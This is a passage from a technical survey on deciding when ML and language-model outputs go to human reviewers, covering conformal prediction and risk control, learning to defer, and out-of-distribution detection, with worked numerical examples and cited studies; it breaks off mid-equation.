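*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on language models. Three models released in 2025 answered ten-option exam questions in eight subjects. Over four rounds, they received summaries of one another's responses and could change their answers. In each round, every model wrote a probability for each option, and the system averaged the three. The study used half of the questions in each subject for calibration. The system acted when the set contained one option and counted all other cases as escalations, though no human reviewers took part.

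With a 5% target for misses, the conformal sets contained the right answer between 93.0% and 97.6% of the time in each round, including on two further benchmarks. On 586 of 4,158 test questions, the models finished with the same wrong answer, and a system that acts whenever the models agree would have acted on all of them. The final sets contained more than one option in 81.9% of these cases, compared with 31.9% of the 3,434 cases where the models agreed on the right answer. If a person had reviewed the unanimous answers whose final sets contained more than one option, they would have reviewed 39% of all unanimous answers and seen 82% of the unanimous errors.

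The subjects differed enormously, as the results for four of them show.

| Subject | Unanimous errors flagged | Unanimous correct answers flagged | Questions that never got a single-answer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% | 12.8% |
| Economics | 62.0% | 26.5% | 26.1% |
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% | 93.8% |

In law, the trigger escalated nearly everything and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, the models were already right about 95% of the time, so the target was easy to meet and the sets failed to escalate 31 of the 35 unanimous errors. Both results are consistent with the guarantee, which limits how often the sets miss the right answer but does not ensure that they are useful for choosing what to review.

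A much simpler rule did almost as well. It escalated every case where the top option's average probability was below 95%, which flagged 79.4% of the unanimous errors and 26.8% of the unanimous correct answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are competitive, but see the guarantee and the shortlist for reviewers as advantages of the conformal version. The guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that acts as soon as any round yields a single answer.

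### Limiting the errors that nobody reviews

An organisation may care less about sets than about wrong outputs that go out unchecked. Conformal risk control addresses this directly. Each case has a loss, which is 1 if the system answers wrongly without review and 0 if the answer is right or the case goes to a person. The method picks the loosest confidence threshold at which the average loss on the n calibration cases is at most

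α − (1 − α)/n.

With 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% target, the average loss on the calibration cases can be at most 9.91%, which leaves a small safety margin. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its expected loss is then at most 10%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the truth and 0 otherwise.

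This limit applies to errors as a share of all cases. If a system handles 1,000 cases, answers 500 of them without review and gets 50 of those wrong, its loss is 5%, but the error rate among its unreviewed outputs is 10%. Someone who receives an unreviewed output would want to know the second figure.

The error rate among unreviewed outputs is harder to control than the number of unreviewed errors. A stricter threshold never increases the number of errors, and the proof of conformal risk control relies on this. But it can increase the error rate, for example by sending ten correct outputs to review and no wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that when a stricter threshold can increase the loss, the method's loss can be arbitrarily close to the worst possible. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) recovers a guarantee for cases where the chosen threshold is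 stable, meaning that it hardly depends on any single calibration case.

In selective risk control, Angelopoulos and Bates start with a strict threshold that only the most confident outputs pass. They count the errors among those outputs in the calibration set and compute a cautious upper estimate of the true error rate. If the estimate is below the target, they loosen the threshold and repeat the test, keeping the last threshold that passes before the first failure. Suppose the target is 5% and the team accepts a 10% risk that the true error rate exceeds it. With 15 errors among 500 outputs, the observed rate is 3% and the upper estimate is about 4.2%, so the threshold passes. Three errors among 100 outputs give the same observed rate, but the smaller sample raises the upper estimate to about 6.6%, so the threshold fails. The guarantee covers the error rate among unreviewed outputs, with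 90% confidence over the draw of calibration cases. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends guarantees of this kind to errors that vary in size, such as the gap between a patient's predicted and actual outcome.

Several language-model systems use such thresholds to pass hard cases to a larger model. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used cheaper models to judge which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, and passed a case to a stronger model when the cheaper model's confidence was too low. On a dataset where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the system judged almost 80% of cases and agreed with people on more than 80% of those. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026), compressed versions of eleven medical models kept the cases they could handle and passed the rest to the uncompressed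 versions. With a 5% limit on disagreement, the two versions disagreed on an average of 2.9% of the cases kept and 45.3% of those passed on. The threshold found the cases where compression tended to change the answer, but the test didn't establish which version was medically right.

### Guarantees inherit errors in the labels

In all these guarantees, "error" means disagreement with the labels in the calibration set. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter for systems that turn questions into database queries. For each question, a model wrote 50 queries, and the system grouped those that returned the same result. Its confidence was the share of queries in the largest group. Conformal risk control set the confidence threshold for answering, with a 10% limit on wrong answers.

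The calibration labels came from the usual automatic check, which accepts a query if it returns the same table as a reference query on one test database. Two queries with different meanings can return the same table by coincidence. When two database experts judged the answers without seeing the automatic grades, the rate of wrong answers was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another, again counting unanswered questions as harmless. A stricter check that used several databases didn't solve the problem, because it still accepted some wrong answers and rejected many that weren't wrong. The mathematics worked as intended in both cases, but the labels didn't reliably show whether the system had answered the question.

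Someone has to label the calibration cases at least as carefully as the reviewers will later check the outputs. If the labels are automatic or hurried, the guarantee puts a precise limit on the errors as those labels define them, rather than on the errors a careful reviewer would find.

### Limiting false alarms about unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can also attach a guarantee to the distance scores that detect unfamiliar inputs. They compute the score for n reference inputs and compare the new input with them:

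p = (1 + number of reference inputs with a score at least as high) / (n + 1).

A conformal p-value tests whether a new input comes from the same source as a set of reference inputs. It is the share of all these inputs, including the new one, that are at least as far from the training data as the new one. If four of 999 reference inputs are at least that far away, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Escalating every input with a p-value of 5% or less sends at most 5% of familiar inputs to review on average. The calculation needs a clean collection of ordinary inputs but not their correct answers, so it takes much less work than labelled calibration.

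Angelopoulos and Bates applied the idea to abusive comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They scored comments with an existing toxicity model and calibrated the trigger on harmless comments, limiting false alarms to 10% of them. The trigger caught 70% of the toxic comments. If 20 comments in 1,000 were toxic, it would flag 14 of them along with 98 harmless ones, so only one flagged comment in eight would be toxic.

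A reviewer would rather have a limit on the share of false alarms among the cases sent for review. The average of this share is the false discovery rate. To keep it below 10% across 1,000 cases, the standard procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.1 × k/1,000, and escalates those k cases. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that this limit holds for conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same reference inputs. But a small reference collection can make the procedure useless. With 999 reference inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1%, so the procedure escalates either at least ten cases or none.

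*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the false discovery rate is an average, so the share of alarms that are false can be much higher on a particular day. None of these guarantees limits how many unfamiliar inputs go undetected, because an unfamiliar input with an ordinary score also gets an ordinary p-value. Calibration can turn a distance score into a trigger with a known false-alarm rate, but it can't make the score better at separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

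### The guarantee is an average over cases

The main objection is that a guarantee on overall coverage can hide failures on the inputs that the training data covers least. Suppose these inputs make up 5% of traffic and their prediction sets contain the truth only 50% of the time. If conformal coverage is 92.1% for all other inputs, the overall figure is still 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 92.1%, or 90%. Out of 1,000 cases, the sets miss the truth in 25 of the 50 that belong to the thinly covered group. A team that checks only the overall figure sees that the target is met and has no reason to suspect a problem.

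Calibration does little to correct this because the group is usually rare in the calibration set too. Of 99 calibration scores, about five come from the group, and the other 94 largely determine the threshold. If the model is unsure about an input from the group, the set contains several answers and the input goes to a person anyway. But standard classifiers can be confident and wrong on inputs far from their training data, and then the set contains one wrong answer and nobody reviews the input.

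*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

What such a patient wants is conditional coverage, a guarantee that holds for every input separately:

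P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues state the result for numerical predictions: if a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly. When features vary continuously, every input has zero probability of occurring exactly. The data then contain no other case exactly like a given input, and nearby cases are informative only if similar inputs have similar answers. The guarantee must hold even for distributions where they don't, so the method can rule out almost nothing.

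Plaut and colleagues, studying agents that ask for help, assumed that advice about one case carries over to similar ones. Conformal methods don't require this assumption, but their guarantee doesn't cover individual cases.

Barber and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement, that the guarantee hold within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to make sets that miss the truth in at most αδ of all cases. Even if every miss then falls in one group of size δ, the miss rate there is at most α. Protecting every group of at least 5% of traffic at the 90% level would thus require an overall conformal coverage of 1 − 0.1 × 0.05, or 99.5%. The paper's main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better. This is a serious drawback for a review system, since sets that must contain the truth 99.5% of the time will often contain several answers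 and send the case to a person. With 99 calibration cases, the threshold would be the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so every set would include every answer. A finite threshold requires at least 199 cases.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

The impossibility results apply to guarantees for every input or every large group. Defenders of the method reply that organisations usually know which groups they are worried about and can ask for guarantees for only those groups.

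The simplest way to make the guarantee hold within each group is to calibrate each group separately. Angelopoulos and Bates prove that if a medical system uses a separate threshold for each ethnic group, computed from that group's calibration cases, the 90% guarantee holds within each. They give a similar method for the categories being predicted, so that prediction sets can be equally reliable for patients with and without cancer. Zhang and colleagues do this for cell types, because some rare types matter clinically. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers overlapping groups, such as patients over 70 and patients with diabetes.

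Separate calibration would fix the example above, but it requires labels from the region where the data is thin. Collecting 99 calibration cases from a group that makes up 5% of traffic means labelling about 1,980 random cases, or finding a way to pick out members of the group. The group's threshold would also rise until its sets contained the truth 90% of the time, so more of them would contain several answers and many more of the group's cases would go to reviewers. Advocates of escalating unfamiliar inputs want the same outcome, but their approach doesn't require those labels.

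The 2023 paper *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* replaces fixed groups with a chosen family of shifts. A shift reweights the inputs, for example by counting patients near age 20 more heavily than others. The guarantee holds under every shift in the family. In a simulation with one input variable, ordinary split conformal prediction gave an interval of the same width everywhere, while the new method widened it where the data varied more. Barber and colleagues propose a related guarantee for neighbourhoods, such as all patients within a certain distance of a given patient. They show that this guarantee becomes harder to provide as the family of neighbourhoods becomes more complex.

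These replies answer the objection for groups that someone thought of in advance and can find examples of. A new kind of insurance claim that no one has named and that is absent from the calibration set has no guarantee of its own. Escalating inputs by their distance from known cases could still catch it, if the distance score reflects the difference.

### The guarantee doesn't fix the number of reviews

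Like Chow's rule, the methods above do not set the number of reviews in advance. They choose a threshold to meet an error target, even if that sends reviewers more cases than they can handle.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the minimum. If a model is wrong in a share μ of all cases and the target for unreviewed outputs is α, then even a perfect ranking has to escalate at least

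(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the cases. In the running example of 1,000 cases a day with 80 errors, a 5% target requires at least 0.03/0.95 of them, or 32 reviews. Reviewing 32 errors leaves 48 among 968 outputs, just under 5%. A 1% target requires at least 71 reviews. Both fit a budget of 100.

On harder tasks, even the minimum share of inputs that must be escalated can be more than reviewers can handle. Kotte tested open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. When finding names in news text, the largest model had an average loss of 24% and the smallest 42%. Meeting a 10% target therefore required escalating at least 15.6% of the texts with the largest model and 35.6% with the smallest. On a set of open-ended factual questions, five of the models had an average error rate of 80%, and the minimum was 78%. The strongest current models make fewer errors, which lowers the minimum. An organisation can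 calculate its own minimum from its model's error rate before calibrating a threshold.

Imperfect scores need more reviews than the minimum. Of the two invented scores with an AUROC of 0.75, score A puts half of the 80 errors at the very top and so meets the 5% target with 32 reviews. Score B, which spreads the errors more widely, needs about 306, three times the budget. A valid guarantee is available with either score, and the difference is entirely in the workload. (Allowing for uncertainty in the calibration would raise both numbers.)

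With some scores, the review workload stays high at any error target. On a chemical data set, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour score that gave single-answer sets for at most about 40% of cases, so at least about 60% would have gone to a reviewer whatever the target. The random audit in Zhang and colleagues' system also uses up reviews. Auditing 10% of 1,000 cases would take all 100 available reviews, leaving none for cases with several possible labels.

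Researchers have begun to account for the review workload. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) designs sets that contain a single answer as often as possible for a given conformal coverage, which should reduce escalations. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives simultaneous guarantees for the error rate among accepted outputs, the share of cases the system accepts, and the net benefit after accounting for escalation. An operator can then learn before deployment that the available staff cannot meet a target.

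An organisation can also start with its review budget, setting the trigger to escalate about 100 of 1,000 cases and then using a separate set of labelled cases to compute an upper estimate of the error rate among the other 900. If its score is like score B, 100 reviews leave about 65 errors among the 900 unreviewed outputs, a rate of 7.2%. To bring that down to 5%, the organisation would need a better score, a better model or more reviewers, whichever calibration method it uses.

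## The case for learning where people do better than the model

The calculations so far mostly assume that a reviewer who opens a case corrects any error in it. But the reviewer may also get the case wrong, or replace a correct output with a wrong one. Some researchers therefore think cases should not be ranked by distance from the training data or by low confidence. Either can indicate that the model is likely to fail, but handing a case to a person reduces errors only if the person is more likely than the model to be right. Their alternative, learning to defer, uses records of past human decisions to estimate which cases meet that condition. The person then decides those cases instead of checking the model's answers.

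*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the idea with an example about skin cancer. A model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, so a confidence trigger passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should hand over more cases than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

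### Comparing two chances of being right

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the optimal rule. Let Y be the correct answer for input x and M the person's answer. The combined system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever

P(M = Y | x) ≥ max_y P(Y = y | x).

The left side is the person's chance of being right. The right side is the chance that the most likely answer is right, which is the best any model can do with the information in x. A person can do better if they have information that isn't in x, such as what the claimant said on the phone.

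Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about one insurance claim, and the reviewer has a 60% chance. On a second claim, the model has a 90% chance and the reviewer 97%. Under the rule, the model handles the first claim and the reviewer handles the second, while a confidence trigger would send the first claim to the reviewer before the second. On average, deferring 100 claims like the first adds 10 errors, and deferring 100 like the second removes 7.

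This version of the rule leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time. If a review costs c and an error costs L, deferring saves money only when the person's advantage exceeds c/L. At the earlier figures of $5 per review and $50 per error, the advantage must exceed 10 percentage points, so the model should keep both claims. The second becomes worth deferring when an error costs more than about $71. Madras and colleagues prove that if the person does equally well on every input, learning to defer reduces to rejecting cases at a fixed cost, as in Chow's rule.

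Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients. A second model with extra information stood in for the human decision-maker. In one version, the experimenters flipped 30% of its decisions about younger defendants or male patients, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. The learned rule deferred to the decision-maker more often in the group where it was reliable than in the other. The best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone. A threshold on the model's score couldn't have adapted this way, because the score doesn't show which group a case belongs to.

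### Training a "defer" class

Nobody knows the two probabilities in the rule, so a system has to learn from examples when to defer. Each example contains an input, the correct answer and the person's answer. The goal is to minimise the system's total errors, counting the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the rest. However, neural networks learn by small adjustments to their weights, and a small adjustment usually changes no decision, so the error count stays the same and can't be used to work out which way to adjust. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function designed to lead to the same decisions.

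Mozannar and Sontag give the classifier one extra output, "defer", alongside its K possible answers. Softmax then gives each of the K + 1 outputs a share q. If the correct answer is y and the person answered m, the loss is

−log q(y) − 1[m = y] log q(defer),

where 1[m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards a large share for the correct answer. The second rewards a large share for "defer", but only on examples the person got right. Since the shares must add up to one, the two terms compete.

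Let h be the person's chance of being right. When the average loss is at its minimum, each answer y has a share of P(Y = y | x)/(1 + h), and "defer" has a share of h/(1 + h). If the first insurance claim has two possible answers, with chances of 70% and 30%, their shares are about 44% and 19%, and the share for "defer" is 37.5%, so the model answers. For the second claim, the shares are about 46% and 5% for the two answers and 49% for "defer", so the system defers. Choosing the largest share reproduces the optimal rule because all the shares have the same denominator.

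A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions yields the optimal decisions. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their loss is consistent. They also show that a natural extension of Madras and colleagues' loss to more than two answers is not. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, a system trained with the extended loss learned never to defer.

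Consistency is a limited guarantee because real networks can't represent every function and training data is finite. Mozannar and Sontag note that it may not guarantee much when the model can't represent the optimal rule. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) develop guarantees for restricted classes of models. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* finds that, when there are several experts to choose from, training with some consistent losses still suppresses rare specialists. This is a serious fault for unusual inputs, because a rare specialist may be the only person who can answer correctly.

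### Leaving the model fixed

One-stage methods train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so the classifier can concentrate on cases that people find hard. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a model that can only separate answers with a straight line. The person handles the larger group perfectly. A model trained on all the data has to fit one line to both groups and probably fits neither well. If it can leave the larger group to the person, it can fit the smaller one well. In 200 simulations, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training. The gain required a version of the loss that didn't train the classifier on examples the person got right. The standard version only matched separate training.

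Two-stage methods leave the model and the people unchanged and learn only how to divide cases between them. An organisation that rents its model may have no other choice. One simple method trains a second model to predict whether the person will be right, then compares that prediction with the first model's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that this method is also consistent, but it did worse than joint training when data was limited. With 2,000 training images and a simulated person who knew five of the ten classes, it reached 62% accuracy, against 70% for joint training.

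Mozannar and Sontag also used answers from real people, who were right about 95.2% of the images on average (91.0% for cats and 97.8% for horses). Their main method reached 96.3% accuracy, and a system using separate confidence estimates reached 95.1%. But the first system deferred 48% of the images to people and the second deferred 21%, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better with the same number of reviews. Both deferred far more than a budget of 100 reviews per 1,000 cases would allow.

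### The records it needs

Learning to defer requires records of human decisions on the same kind of cases, along with the correct answers. Confidence triggers and distance scores can work without the human decisions. Mozannar and Sontag reduced the number of human decisions needed by collecting them for 5,000 images and training a model to predict where people would err on another 50,000.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) assigns inputs to experts without training a deferral rule. It uses conformal prediction sets to find ambiguous inputs, then picks the expert best able to distinguish between the answers in the set, based on a small sample of each expert's past decisions. When data was scarce, this matched or beat learned deferral with up to 91.3% fewer expert labels.

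A reviewer's accuracy on rare cases is hard to estimate even with good records. If a group makes up 1% of cases, 1,000 recorded decisions contain about ten from that group. If the reviewer got nine of those right, a 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's accuracy runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, which is too wide to tell whether the reviewer does better than a model with 80% accuracy.

The rule has nothing to learn from when neither the model's training data nor the human records contain similar cases, as with a new kind of insurance claim. Its estimates of how well the model and the reviewers would do are then both extrapolations. In a one-stage system, "defer" is one of the network's outputs, so Hein and colleagues' result about extreme inputs applies to it. Far from the data, one output usually comes to dominate, and nothing in the training ensures that it is "defer". A learned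 rule can therefore leave to the model the cases that advocates of escalating unfamiliar inputs most want people to see.

An organisation could send unfamiliar cases to people by default, which may be sensible because a person can look something up or call a colleague. But this assumes that people handle these cases better than the model does, and there are no records to confirm it.

### A test on photographs of the eye

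Because learned rules are fitted to the training cases, they could also be less reliable than uncertainty scores when inputs change. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested this in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* with 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to recognise glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres. About 3% of the images showed it. They used 70% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, and built every method on the same type of image network.

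They compared two learned methods with five measures of uncertainty. The one-stage method used the loss from *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*. The two-stage method fed the predictions and uncertainty of an ensemble into a small second network, which either gave a diagnosis or deferred. One uncertainty measure was based on a single network's softmax output. The other four measured how much ten predictions varied:

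- The ensemble consists of ten networks.
- SWAG draws ten sets of weights from a distribution fitted to the weights that one network passes through during training.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs one network ten times, randomly switching off some of its features each time.
- A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution over its weights and draws from it ten times.

The table gives each method's accuracy without deferral. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on healthy eyes and on eyes with glaucoma, so guessing scores about 50%. The last column shows results on images from a camera that was not used for the training data.

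| Method | Glaucoma images classified correctly | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 53.2% | 73.5% | 44.4% |
| Ensemble | 49.4% | 73.5% | 50.8% |
| SWAG | 70.5% | 76.6% | 46.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64.6% | 76.6% | 55.2% |
| Bayesian neural network | 39.0% | 67.4% | 54.1% |
| One-stage deferral | 64.3% | 74.6% | 54.8% |
| Two-stage deferral | 44.2% | 71.1% | 49.6% |

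Wundram and Baumgartner then measured balanced accuracy on the images that each method kept. This figure should rise as a method defers more images, if it defers the right ones. On ordinary test images, accuracy rose for softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network, but fell steadily for Monte Carlo dropout. Both learned methods deferred errors well at first, but one deteriorated at a deferral rate of around 15% and the other at around 40%. The two-stage method had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have misclassified them.

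Both learned methods were also hard to adjust. Changing the deferral rate meant training a new model with a different cost setting, and small changes in the setting caused large changes in the rate. An operator who can review 10% of images might therefore struggle to get a method to defer that share, although neither method had yet deteriorated at that rate. The uncertainty measures were hard to adjust too, because most of their values were close to zero and a slightly lower threshold sometimes made a method defer every image.

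The experimenters added five levels of blur and five of random noise to the test images to simulate a shift in the inputs. Blur made little difference to most methods. With moderate noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more. The two-stage method got worse at every deferral rate because it was deferring images it would have classified correctly and keeping those it got wrong. For the one-stage method, lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes reduced the number of deferrals.

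These results favour uncertainty scores over a trained "defer" output when familiar images become noisy. They are weaker evidence on whether it helps to know where people do better, because neither learned method used any doctor's decisions. Both gave deferral a fixed penalty, which Madras and colleagues had shown to be equivalent to ordinary rejection, so the study in effect compared ways of predicting the model's own errors. Noise may also make an image harder for a doctor to read, and the optimal rule would account for that. The study covered one disease and only two learned methods, as Wundram and Baumgartner acknowledge.

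Images from the new camera are the closest match to thinly covered inputs, and every method did little better than guessing on them. The two-stage method missed every case of glaucoma. Wundram and Baumgartner didn't measure deferral on these images, since a model that performs this badly isn't worth using even on the images it wouldn't defer. In practice, every image from the new camera should go to a doctor, and a rule based on the camera's name would be enough to send them there. The study didn't test whether a distance score would have detected the change.

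### Reviewers who are new or who change

A rule trained on one reviewer's record can fail when another reviewer takes over. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) trains on many people so that the rule can adapt to a new person from a few examples of their decisions. In *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025) found that this approach performed poorly when the new person's speciality differed from those of the people in the training data.

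Their own method keeps an explicit record for each type of answer. If a person got t out of n example cases right, their estimated accuracy is (t + 1)/(n + 2). Nine right out of ten gives 83%, and no examples gives 50%. The deferral rule uses these estimates and their uncertainty instead of a learned profile of the person.

Strong and colleagues tested it on four sets of medical images with simulated experts, each perfect at one type of answer. On blood cells, when the experts had new specialities and knew little outside them, accuracy averaged across all deferral rates was 83%, compared with 65% for the earlier method. When the experts knew more outside their specialities, the averages were 93% and 90%. The new method needed 120 example decisions from each expert. The earlier one also needed each expert's answers for the 11,959 images used to train the rule. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen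 Experts* takes a similar approach and also reports gains with real human annotators.

Tracking the expert's accuracy for each type of answer helps little with unusual inputs. For a strange image of a common cell, the estimate is the expert's usual accuracy on that cell, even if the expert has never seen an image like it. For a type of cell on which the expert has no record, the estimate starts at 50%, so a model that is 90% confident looks like the better choice, whether or not that confidence is justified.

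People's accuracy also varies over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The optimal rule for deferring to a person therefore uses their chance of being right on that input at that time. Mou and colleagues use a network with a memory, which receives the result of the person's most recently checked decision. With simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, this network produced more accurate systems than a rule that ignored time. The method requires someone to check whether the person was right, preferably before their accuracy changes again.

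A system that never defers a certain kind of case also never learns whether people have become better at it. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an algorithm that sometimes chooses at random among the possible answers and the available experts. In the main version, the probability of a random choice at case t is t^(−1/3), capped at one half. The algorithm therefore makes about 150 random choices in the first 1,000 cases, and the probability falls to 1% by the millionth case. Under the paper's assumptions, the total excess loss compared with the best fixed linear rule grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T cases, so the average excess loss approaches zero.

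With four possible answers and three experts, four out of seven of those random choices would give an answer without regard to the input. This may be tolerable when sorting news articles, which was one of the paper's tests, but not when diagnosing patients. A hospital could restrict the random choices to doctors, but it would then use some of its review time on cases the rule would otherwise have left to the model.

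## The case against relying on detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Learned deferral has little evidence to use when a case resembles neither the training data nor the reviewers' records, and sceptics doubt that a detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch such cases. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas can't repair the usual detectors, because these rely on a classifier that only learned to separate its own classes. A large distance in the classifier's features means that the input produces unusual features, and low confidence means that the classifier is unsure which of its labels fits, but neither shows whether the input came from a different distribution.

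### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues trained an image network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it photographs of dogs. Dogs share the traits that separate cats from airplanes and trucks (perhaps fur or legs), and the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the training features, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

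Liu and colleagues constrain a network's weights to prevent this kind of overlap, but the networks in these experiments didn't have that constraint.

To find out how much of the error comes from the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. This "oracle" has labelled examples of the unfamiliar images, which a real detector lacks, so its remaining error is roughly the minimum for any detector using those features. The minimum is approximate because the oracle draws a straight boundary and a detector could use a curved one. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from categories outside ImageNet's 1,000, the oracle's error (1 minus its AUROC) was more than 5% even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data.

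Real detectors do considerably worse than the oracle, mostly because they can't identify which features matter. A feature list holds hundreds of numbers, and only a few directions may separate a given kind of unfamiliar input from the familiar ones. When the experimenters used the unfamiliar images to pick the best 32 to 256 directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and of nature. An organisation would have to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect before it could choose the right directions.

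### Doubt about the label

Confidence scores have a different weakness, because models can be confident about unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models on three collections of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images as familiar. The maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average, and three similar scores each missed more than 60%. All four scores performed at about chance level on photographs of striped textures, which the models classified with confidence.

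The scores also flagged ambiguous images as unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, any of which could be the right label, so a good model's predictions on them are uncertain even though they come from its training distribution. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Even a detector as weak as the softmax score, which misses 66.5% of unfamiliar inputs, can make a review queue more useful. An uninformative score would miss 95% at the same threshold. If 20 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, the softmax score would flag about 7 of them, along with 49 ordinary cases. A random selection of 56 cases would include about one unfamiliar case.

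The language test went worse. BART, a language model from 2019, had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and was right 96.3% of the time on familiar text. The confidence scores missed 95.0% to 95.7% of sentence pairs based on image captions, no better than an uninformative score, and 82.6% to 88.4% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles. However, the test measured whether the scores detected the change in text, not whether BART's answers were wrong. BART may have judged many of the caption pairs correctly, because they use the same three labels as the training data.

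### Training on unfamiliar examples

If the trouble is that classifiers never see anything unfamiliar, the obvious remedy is to show them some. Outlier exposure adds a collection of unfamiliar examples to the training data and teaches the model to spread its probability evenly over all K answers when it sees one. The model minimises

average of [−log p(y|x)] + α × average of [−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k|x′)],

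where the first average covers ordinary examples x with correct answers y, the second covers the outliers x′, and α sets how much the outliers count.

Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, with pictures from other categories as outliers. Detection improved on most new collections but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Accuracy on familiar categories fell by more than 10% under unfamiliar conditions, such as when photographs were blurred or came from another source. For an organisation short of reviewers, the better detection is not worth this loss, because the model makes more mistakes on inputs it used to recognise, such as blurred cars, and people have more errors to find.

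A more direct remedy is to add an extra class for "anything else". In one test, a network was trained with keyboards and porcupines as the ordinary classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ordinary classes.

Ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs by disagreement between models, but in principle enough training data would remove that disagreement. Models trained on enough photographs of cats and dogs would all settle on the same rule, so they would agree even about a photograph of an airplane, which would still be unfamiliar. Li and colleagues illustrated this by estimating the uncertainty in a network's final layer. As they added ordinary training data, the estimate shrank and detection got worse. But all the candidate models in that test shared the same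 features, so it doesn't show how quickly separately trained networks come to agree on unfamiliar inputs.

### Why likelihood alone can't settle the matter

Unlike a classifier, a generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, but flagging inputs to which it gives a low probability density p(x) can still miss unfamiliar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and concluded that likelihood alone can't identify a model's own training data.

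Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density model would not be enough. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are

P(OOD|x) / P(familiar|x) = [p(x|OOD) / p(x)] × [P(OOD) / P(familiar)],

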